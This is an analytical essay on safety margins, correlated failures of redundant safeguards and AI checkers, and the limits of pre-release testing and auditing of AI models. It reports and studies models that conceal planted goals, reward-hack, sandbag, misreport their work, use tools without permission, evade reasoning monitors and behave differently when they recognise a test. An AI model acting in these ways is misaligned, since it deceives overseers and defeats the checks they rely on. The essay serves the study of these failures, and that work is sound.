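The other common buffer is to treat a capability as present before anyone has demonstrated it. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* requires "appropriate safety margins" when the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. For example, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It also treats the result of a single round of tests as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. OpenAI described a similar approach in June 2025, when it was strengthening its safeguards as its models approached the threshold for dangerous biological abilities.

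Anthropic did something comparable in February 2026, when it published a special report on sabotage even though it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate AI research to the degree that would require one. It admitted that that level of ability was getting harder to rule out with confidence.

OpenAI's 2026 framework still includes this kind of margin, though without a number. It is more practical than a compute buffer because a developer needs to know only that its evidence is inconclusive, not how far away the danger is. But if tests rarely rule out danger, the developer has to apply the strictest safeguards to nearly every model.

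The main weakness of OpenAI's margin is that it applies only to the four categories of danger listed in its framework: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Treating a model as dangerous in biology allows for errors in measuring its biological abilities. Some of the resulting safeguards, such as better security, would also help against other dangers, but harm outside the four categories has no threshold and so no margin. NASA's multiplier, by contrast, applies to the total chance of losing the crew, whatever the cause.

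### When something looks for the weak point

A safety factor works best when failures grow gradually along a known scale, as when a slightly overloaded beam bends before it breaks. A load also doesn't search for a structure's weak point, but an optimizer might. Suppose one in a million of the plans open to an AI would be disastrous. If the AI picked plans at random, multiplying the estimated risk by 5 would give 1 in 200,000, which might be a sensible allowance for error. But if the AI always picks the highest-scoring plan and that plan is disastrous, the chance of disaster is 100 percent. The original estimate is then too low by a factor of a million, and multiplying it by 5 makes no useful difference.

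The estimate for HAWK-512 was wrong by a factor of about four trillion, so a fivefold margin would not have helped either. Cryptographers do use margins successfully against intelligent attackers, but those margins are far larger than NASA's and can be measured in steps of computation.

This objection seems right for AI systems that search hard through many plans, and weaker for those that don't. Designers can respond by applying the safety margin to the search itself. Goldilocks' Law, a result from Marklund and colleagues, doesn't specify how far to hold an agent back. But the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a design, called a quantilizer, that has a simple bound.

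A quantilizer starts from a collection of ordinary plans, such as those that people would propose for the task. It ranks them by score and then picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the very best. If b is the chance that an ordinary plan is disastrous, then

P(disaster) ≤ b/q.

This is because a plan in the top fraction q becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other plan becomes impossible. Even if all the disastrous plans are near the top, their total probability can rise by at most a factor of 1/q. If b is one in a million and the AI picks from the best 1 percent, the risk is at most 1 in 10,000. If it picks from the best 0.01 percent, the bound weakens to 1 in 100, and as q approaches zero the guarantee disappears.

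This is a safety factor in the engineering sense, and it covers exploits that nobody has listed. It also limits the AI's usefulness, since the AI never does better than the best ordinary plan. The risk adds up over many decisions.

Designers can also limit how widely an AI acts. If serious damage would take 10,000 emails an hour, a limit of 1,000 gives a tenfold margin, however cleverly the AI words its emails. But the limit protects only against harms that require many emails, and a single message containing a stolen password might do serious damage.

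The quantilizer's bound covers more kinds of harm, but designers need an estimate of b to use it. The bound is proportional to b, so if ordinary plans are a hundred times as dangerous as the designers think, the bound is a hundred times too low. NASA's contractors faced a similar task when they estimated the risk of an ordinary Shuttle flight, and their first two answers differed by a factor of at least 28.

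## Redundant programs that failed together

Quantilizers and safety factors both depend on an estimate of the ordinary risk. Redundancy seems to require less knowledge. If a developer puts several safeguards between an AI and a disaster, nobody has to know how each one might fail, as long as they don't all fail at once. If the first fails in a way nobody anticipated, the second may still prevent the disaster.

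Suppose three safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 0.1 percent. Now suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's failures come from a single cause that defeats all three. That cause alone makes them fail together 2 percent of the time, which is twenty times worse. More generally, if n safeguards each fail with probability p, and a share β of those failures has a common cause, then

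P(all fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ.

Adding safeguards shrinks only the second term, so with ten safeguards the figure would still be 2 percent. If the safeguards failed independently, it would be one in ten billion. Engineers call β the beta factor, and anyone who multiplies the failure rates together assumes it is zero.

Redundancy works well for hardware because physical parts tend to wear out at different times, so a spare usually works when the first part breaks. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that redundancy may not work as well against mistakes in software, because a second copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the first. Engineers therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write their own version of a program, all the versions run at once, and the system accepts the majority's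 answer. By the 1980s Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the wing flaps of its A310.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of this idea, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, in 1986. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more random inputs and compared their results with a 28th version's, which had already passed millions of tests.

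Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

Some overlap would happen by chance. If P₀ is the probability that no program fails on a given input and P₁ the probability that exactly one does, then P = 1 − P₀ − P₁ is the probability that two or more fail. Both can be calculated from the programs' individual failure rates if the failures are independent. The result is about 126 shared failures in a million inputs, a tenth of what Knight and Leveson observed. Their test statistic was

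z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

where K is the observed number of shared failures and n is the number of inputs. It measures how many standard deviations separate the observation from the prediction. A value above 2.33 would have let them reject independence with 99 percent confidence, and they got 100.51.

Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle between the points could be zero but all forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. One of their programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

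The programmers hadn't copied from each other, and the shared failures included programs from both universities. Programs can fail together just because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each program has a 50 percent chance of failing on any hard input but never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on 0.5 percent of all inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0025 percent of inputs, but in this example they both fail on 0.25 percent, a hundred times as many.

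### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students attacked the experiment. They objected that the programmers were students working casually, that 200 tests were too few, and that the program was too small. They also said that a more disciplined experiment at UCLA had produced different results. Researchers there had removed 82 faults from six programs before the programs were accepted, and had found only one identical pair among those faults.

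In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered around 1990 that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults but had not reported any test of whether programs failed on the same inputs. Programs can do so without sharing an identical fault. In the 1986 experiment, some faults in apparently unrelated parts of different programs caused failures on the same inputs. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had also tested 20 programs, written by a method close to UCLA's, and rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently. That result is a strong answer to the claim that better methods would have made the failures independent.

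Knight and Leveson claimed less than their critics supposed. They concluded that independence failed for this one program, not that N-version programming was useless. It worked rather well in their data. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version Design Versus one Good Version*, averaged the results over every possible group of three programs and found that majority voting cut failures from about 698 per million inputs to 37, a 19-fold reduction. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, voting would have cut failures more than 600-fold.

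The benefit is also hard to predict. Littlewood and colleagues found that in the NASA experiment, the same kind of voting cut failures only about twofold under one set of simulated conditions and 64-fold under another. An aircraft builder needs to know the figure beforehand. American regulators want critical systems in airliners to fail at most once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, which is too long to test directly. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments also can't justify assuming that programs fail independently at such low failure rates. A developer who claims that several AI safeguards together make disaster extremely unlikely has the same difficulty.

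### AI systems that make the same mistakes

AI has made it cheap to write a program several times. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents and the original specification. They paired 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake, calculating the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

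Here too, voting cut the average, from 387 failures per million inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one program accounted for more than half of the individual failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that program.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested code from twelve language models on 224 problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among five programs achieved 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24 percent when the same model wrote all five. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. This weakens the case for relying on redundancy to catch unforeseen problems, because unusual inputs are the ones designers are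 most likely to overlook.

The same problem affects AI systems that check other AI systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a similar trend and warns that people may defer more to AI oversight as its errors become more alike.

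More similar errors don't necessarily mean more shared errors, because better models also make fewer of them. Suppose two models judge whether claims are true, each accepts a false claim with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ. The probability that both accept a false claim is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If p is 20 percent and ρ is 0.36, both models accept 9.8 percent of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent, while halving p instead reduces it to 4.2 percent.

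*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found much the same in 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both missed fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. When a developer chooses a second model as a checker, its accuracy therefore probably matters more than who made it.

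Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. In the models' written answers, this check found between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which is how a well-trained checker is likely to make most of its mistakes.

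### When one model learns to fool another

None of these experiments involved a model trying to get past its checker. The research nonprofit FAR.AI had already considered that case in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most plans for aligning an advanced AI relied on helper models to train or check it. FAR.AI argued that the helpers would have exploitable weaknesses, as other models do, and that training an AI to score well with a helper would reward it for finding them. Its main evidence was that superhuman Go programs lost to opponents trained specifically to beat them. The article put the chance of solving this problem before AI transforms society at 20 percent, and recommended methods that would keep working even if the helpers could be fooled.

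That argument predates today's reasoning models but has held up fairly well. Højmark and colleagues' finding that o3 came to side with its grader during training is an example of the incentive FAR.AI described. The newer work on shared errors adds that a helper can also miss a mistake without being fooled, because it would have made the same one.

Safeguards that work in different ways may be less likely to fail together. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that pairs of AI judges missed the same dangerous actions far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The errors of an AI judge and a set of fixed rules were close to independent, though only in tests without an attacker who adapted to them.

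### Do alignment techniques share failures?

Safeguards such as these act on an AI after its training. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether the techniques for making an AI safe in the first place would fail together. They compare seven:

- Human feedback trains an AI on people's ratings of its answers.
- AI feedback uses another model's ratings, based on written principles.
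- Weak-to-strong training has a weaker supervisor teach a more capable AI.
- Debate has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
- Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger one on the combined results.
- Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

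Dung and Mai then consider seven conditions under which a technique might fail. The table gives the cases that their summary marks as clear.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail |
|---|---|
| The AI generalizes from its safety training in a dangerous way | All except Scientist AI |
| The AI learns early in training to fake good behavior | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
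| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes the AI behave badly in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
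| Developers won't accept the cost in money or performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI |

The three techniques easiest to add to current training methods (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong) share almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these alone is very risky. Developers are least likely to pay for the two techniques that have the fewest weaknesses overall. Combining debate with representation engineering is more promising, because the only weakness they share in the table is dangerous generalization. But nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model, or that the two techniques are compatible.

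They also recommend often choosing a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances from the others. Suppose the existing technique fails 10 percent of the time. Adding a second technique that fails 5 percent of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a 5 percent chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 20 percent of the time, but independently of the first, leaves a 2 percent chance.

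This is a useful way to choose research projects, but the table contains judgments, not measurements. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some entries are debatable even on their own account. For example, they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but they mark it in the table as vulnerable to neither. Two techniques that are vulnerable to the same condition can also fail in different cases, just as two programs with geometry mistakes can fail on different inputs.

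A larger limitation is that all seven conditions are risks that people have already identified. Two techniques with nothing in common in the table may still share a weakness that nobody has thought of, so the table is better at showing that a combination is bad than that one is good.

### How much is another layer worth?

Critics of worst-case design can point out that correlated safeguards still help. In Knight and Leveson's data, voting cut failures 19-fold even though the programs were far from independent. A developer would be wrong to refuse an easily added second safeguard because it might share a weakness with the first. Redundancy also covers some failures that nobody has listed. For example, programs that handled angles correctly outvoted those that didn't, even though the programmers who wrote them didn't know others were making that error.

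Defenders can answer that the safeguards may share an unknown cause of failure. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that some future capability defeats all three safeguards in the first example. The chance that they all fail is then at least 1 percent, ten times the figure for independent safeguards, and adding more safeguards would not lower that minimum. Neither tests of the present AI nor an estimate of β from past failures would reveal this risk. The risk also adds up over repeated attempts, and it grows faster if the AI learns from its failures, because the AI is then searching for the safeguards' shared weakness.

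Knight and Leveson suggested that software engineers follow hardware designers, who look for any cause that could make several parts fail at once and change the design to remove it, rather than relying on chance to make their backups different. An AI developer could do the same by asking what each safeguard relies on. If two safeguards use models trained on similar data, or if both assume that the AI doesn't know when it is being watched, replacing one of them may help more than adding a third of the same kind. Yudkowsky's physical barriers are attractive because a metal cage doesn't rely on the AI's training having worked.

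This kind of search can find only the shared assumptions that somebody thinks to question. But it has an advantage over listing exploits, because a developer can see that two safeguards depend on the same assumption without knowing how that assumption might fail. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this reasoning to companies that use AI to write, defend and test the same software. If similar models do all three jobs, none is well placed to notice a mistake they all make.

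## Stress-testing models before release

Unlike a search for shared assumptions, a test can reveal a problem that nobody had thought of, because the people running it only have to recognize the problem when they see it. The builders of Circored, for example, didn't predict the dust, but it was obvious once the plant was running. AI developers stress-test a model before release in the hope of finding unexpected problems the same way, early enough to fix them.

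### The case for testing and fixing

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of the AI company Mechanize, defend this approach for AI. They point out that cars, planes and electricity became much safer because people built successive versions, used them and fixed what went wrong. They were replying to a book in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that AI is different because a clear line separates the systems developers can safely test from the ones that could kill everyone, so developers face a first critical try when they cross it.

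Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp divide. They say Microsoft is between powerless and all-powerful, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, where people can observe problems and correct them. Their main evidence is that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. OpenAI achieved this by releasing models, seeing problems and patching them, not by solving alignment.

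Yudkowsky and Soares compare slow progress to raising captive dragons, which will roast their owners once grown, however long that takes. Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody knows whether slow growth would make dragons safer, because there are no dragons. But the comparison does show where they disagree, which is over whether an AI's behavior at intermediate levels of capability is a good guide to its behavior when it is more powerful. The record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 can't settle this, because none of those models was powerful enough to show the later behavior. Even if developers have to get the last step right the first time, they can still learn a lot from the earlier ones.

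### A model that failed its tests

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

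The second fault seems to have come with the improvement. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this ability against unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

This is good evidence that tests can stop a release, even when stopping it is expensive. It also complicates Barnett and colleagues' account of steady improvement, since a more capable version had become less trustworthy. But deception and overstepping were listed risks that OpenAI already had tests for, so the results don't show how well it would have detected a problem it had no test for.

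Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't make it. This matters for stress-testing because a test protects the public only if somebody acts on a bad result.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later. This time outside testers found a fault that OpenAI could fix before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of two layers of protection against biological misuse: the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and separate classifiers that block them. With both layers working, the model refused every request for help with evading biosecurity screening. With the classifiers turned off, an early version rarely refused. OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused every request on that test.

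A test of the complete system would have missed the model's weakness because the classifiers hid it. To find out whether safeguards are redundant, testers therefore have to switch some of them off. But the testers checked the repair with the same requests that had revealed the fault, so their result doesn't rule out a patch that works only on requests like those.

### Can testers find a flaw they weren't told about?

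Researchers can study how well testing finds unknown flaws by planting a flaw in a model and asking other people to find it, which they call an auditing game. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective that was a form of reward hacking, then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

Marks and colleagues used some clever methods to uncover such secrets. A chatbot learns to write the assistant's replies in a conversation, but an auditor can make it write the user's next message or continue plain text that isn't a conversation. A model that has learned to withhold information in the assistant's replies may reveal it in these other kinds of text.

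It is encouraging that three of the four teams succeeded, but the game tested only one model with one flaw, and nobody can repeat it with people who already know the answer. In 2025, another group found that auditors who could only send a model messages and read its answers couldn't identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the auditing game repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They taught each behavior in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and paired each way with two methods of training the model not to confess.

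The auditor, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeded if any was right.

| The auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a way to alter the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus reports from an automated search for bad behavior | 30.9% |
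| Chat, plus many varied openings that the model has to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many varied prompts that make the model write as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many varied pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second AI model wrote the varied prompts. Without this help, the same three methods did no better than ordinary chat. The auditor often didn't use them, or used them unimaginatively.

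Some tools made the auditor worse. The automated search mostly tried scenarios about sabotage, and an auditor that read its reports tended to pursue the same ideas and ask far fewer questions of its own. Models the researchers had altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they didn't have, which gave the auditor false leads.

In other cases the auditor had the evidence but didn't know what to make of it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. A tool for reading the model's internal activity pointed to programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one. Auditors therefore face the same difficulty that makes unknown unknowns a problem for designers.

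Varying the tests sometimes exposed behavior the auditor had missed. In ordinary chat, the auditor rarely noticed that one model favored Anthropic's researchers. When the auditor made the model write as the user, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies. Without being told to look for favoritism, it found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts against the models that were easier to audit. This is some of the best evidence that stress-testing can find a flaw the testers hadn't thought of.

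The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3 percent of the time against the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent against the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points, and most lowered the success rate.

These rates are hard to apply to a real release. A stronger auditor would probably do better, and the researchers had put less work into some tools than a developer might. But the auditor had advantages that real testers lack. It was told that each model had a planted behavior, and it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Narrow, deliberately planted behaviors may also be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. And because people invented all 14 behaviors, the test included none that people couldn't have imagined.

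### What a clean test proves

Suppose that testers find nothing wrong. If each use of a model fails independently with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result comes from setting this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. To bring the bound down to one failure in a billion uses, testers would need about three billion clean trials. (Good–Turing estimation is no help here, because it needs some recorded failures to work with.)

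The bound is a worst case, and the true failure rate could be zero. But a test of this size easily misses failure rates that matter. If the model fails once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 trials have about a 90 percent chance of finding no failures, and a billion uses would produce about 10,000 of them.

Repeated fixing weakens the result further. Strictly speaking, each change to the model restarts the count, because the earlier trials tested a different model. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions, each of which fails an average of 3 times in 10,000 trials, and releases the first one that completes 10,000 trials without a failure. Each version has a 5 percent chance of passing, but there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass, even though it is no better than the ones that failed.

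Stress-testers can do better than this by choosing difficult situations. If failures are 1,000 times as common in their tests as in ordinary use, 10,000 clean trials provide as much evidence as ten million ordinary ones. But this works only for failures the testers know how to provoke. They may learn very little about whether a model will falsify a sales report by trying to get weapon recipes from it.

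### Forecasting failures too rare to test

Besides counting failures, a test can estimate the chance of failure on each query. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one attempt might still answer it once in a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measured this chance for each query in a small test and used the riskiest queries to forecast how the model would behave on a much larger set.

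Let Q(n) be a level of risk that one query in n reaches or exceeds. For the riskiest queries, they assume that

−log(−log Q(n)) = a · log n + b,

which is a straight line if one plots the left side against log n. They get a and b by fitting the line to the ten riskiest queries in the test, then extend it. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. It predicts that the largest values in many kinds of data follow one of a few standard patterns, and this line corresponds to one of them.

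The formula implies that every tenfold increase in n divides −log Q(n) by the same amount. In this invented example it halves each time.

| Share of queries at least this risky | Chance of a harmful answer | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

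If the developer had asked the model each of 1,000 test queries once, it would almost certainly have given no harmful answer. But among 100,000 queries, the developer should expect to find one that the model answers harmfully 10% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested whether a small sample of queries could forecast the worst result in a much larger set. They generated 100,000 queries asking for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate it without sampling thousands of answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest chance of harmful output among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time.

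Across all the sizes they tried, this figure was 72 percent. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method, which matters because underestimates are worse than overestimates in a safety test.

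They also forecast whether an app developer's instruction, such as to act as a health assistant, would make the model choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question. On questions where no instruction in the test had made the model prefer the bad answer, the forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by an average of 14 percentage points. That is accurate enough for a useful warning, though a model may act differently from how it answers multiple-choice questions.

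This improves on the 3/n bound because developers can use it to anticipate a failure that hasn't happened yet. But the largest sets of queries in the experiments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the tests, while popular models handle billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues also assumed that future queries would come from the same source as the test queries, which won't be true if attackers adapt or people start using the model for something new. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misbehavior by simulating the company's own use of its coding agent, Codex. Tests based on real work should reduce the mismatch between test queries and future ones, but they can't include work that nobody has yet given to an AI.

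Jones and colleagues had to decide what counted as a harmful answer before they could forecast how likely it was. Their method can therefore deal with defined risks that are too rare to show up in a test, but it can't find a kind of failure that nobody has defined.

### Problems that training hides

Wentworth thinks testing and fixing can make matters worse. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, he imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors, but they also make the program fail without reporting anything, so the dashboard looks better even though customers are no better off.

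He thinks that training an AI on people's ratings has the same effect, fixing some problems and moving others to where the raters don't look. This can happen even if the AI isn't clever or deceptive, because people systematically overlook some things and training will favor whatever they overlook. The robot hand that hovered in front of the camera is a simple example.

Suppose a model has 100 flaws that testers can see. The developers train against each one, which removes the flaw 80 percent of the time and hides it from the testers the other 20 percent. When they finish, the testers find no flaws, though 20 remain. The model is much better than before, but not as good as the test results suggest.

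On this view, part of the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 may be problems that became hidden. Wentworth's argument doesn't show how large that part is. AuditBench gives some evidence that this can happen, because models that learned not to confess kept their hidden behaviors and became harder to audit. But Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained those models to keep the behavior while hiding it, whereas a developer would be trying to remove it. Developers can also partly protect themselves by keeping some tests out of training and using them only to check the result.

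Wentworth's other objection is that testers may not know what to ask. He imagines someone asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The generator works perfectly, and the person shares the plans without having thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. The AI would have answered truthfully if asked, but as with leaded gasoline, no ordinary test of the product would have revealed the danger.

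A large developer would probably catch the fusion generator, because it already checks for possible use as a weapon. Wentworth's next example is harder. A medieval lord watches an enemy make gunpowder from dung, charcoal and sulfur, which looks to him like a strange ritual. One AI warns him that the powder will explode, and another says that the ritual lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right. He could try the recipe himself, but he would be making explosives by following instructions he doesn't understand from an AI he has no reason to trust. Asking an AI what to test for is therefore most useful to someone who already has grounds to trust it.

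### Is iteration sure to fail?

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) replies to Wentworth. Its author agrees that testing and fixing would probably fail to make a superintelligence safe, and thinks trying it would be reckless, but disagrees with Wentworth about whether anyone can know that it would fail.

The essay describes a hypothetical best case in which a very careful project runs thousands of copies of an AI about as capable as a brilliant person. Its developers have trained it to accept correction and shutdown, and it mostly does so in situations like those in its training. Specialists study its internal activity, read its reasoning and set traps for it. The question is whether they could gradually turn this AI into one that accepts correction reliably.

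The author groups Wentworth's objections into three dangers and gives each a rough chance of causing disaster: 25 percent for a sudden jump in capabilities, 50 percent for deception and hidden problems, and 70 percent for confusion about what the developers really want. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11 percent.

The author offers these figures tentatively, and they depend heavily on the assumption that the three dangers are independent. If the dangers tended to occur together, for example because a careless project would succumb to all of them, the chance of success could be as high as 30 percent. That is still well below the better-than-even odds Yudkowsky says he would accept. So the essay gives little support for relying on iteration alone, but it does count against the claim that iteration can't work.

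Wentworth replied that training affects only what an AI produces, so it can reward the AI for appearing to search its own mind for bad intentions but not for really doing so, and that pretending may be easier. The author answered with the analogy of an algebra student. A teacher who sees correct answers can't be sure the student understands, but can remove hidden devices, set harder problems and ask for explanations. Each test the student passes is some evidence of understanding.

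Wentworth doesn't accept that this works in practice. He thinks people who measure one thing as a stand-in for another usually misunderstand how the two are related, and often can't tell which way a result should change their minds. In his view, fields that make progress anyway have some other source of correction, such as customers who can recognize a bad product.

Wentworth seems too pessimistic about tests in general. Most of Marks's teams found what a model was hiding, but somebody in that experiment knew the answer and could tell the teams whether they were right. His objection is most convincing when developers test a real model for bad intentions, because nobody can tell them whether they are right.

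### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test of its behavior may behave well only until the test ends. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness." An algebra exam doesn't have this weakness, because students who know they are being tested still have to solve the problems.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes how it tested GPT-6.2 Astra, on the day it released the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of evaluation awareness. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

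Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. He adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being tested and didn't always mention it. If so, counting how often a model mentions being tested will underestimate how often it recognizes a test.

But a model can know that it is being tested and still behave the same way elsewhere. The omitted obstacles are also evidence against the idea that the model uses its awareness to look good, since OpenAI's tests could detect this fault. The findings are a reason to trust good test results less, but they don't show how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

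The 3/n bound shows how much could be at stake. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, and that it recognizes a share r of the tests it takes. Only the remaining n(1 − r) trials are informative, so the bound becomes

p ≤ 3 / [n(1 − r)].

If r is 99 percent, 10,000 clean trials count as only 100, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.03 percent to about 3 percent. A billion uses could then produce up to 30 million failures. As r approaches 100 percent, the bound disappears, and no number of clean trials would be reassuring. The calculation assumes that the model never mistakes real use for a test. If it sometimes does, it will behave well in those cases too, and there will be fewer failures.

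Running more trials of the same kind would be inefficient, since 99 in every 100 would be wasted. Making the tests harder to recognize would help more. If developers could reduce r, the share of tests the model recognizes, from 99 to 90 percent, for example by building tests from real work, ten times as many of the 10,000 trials would be useful.

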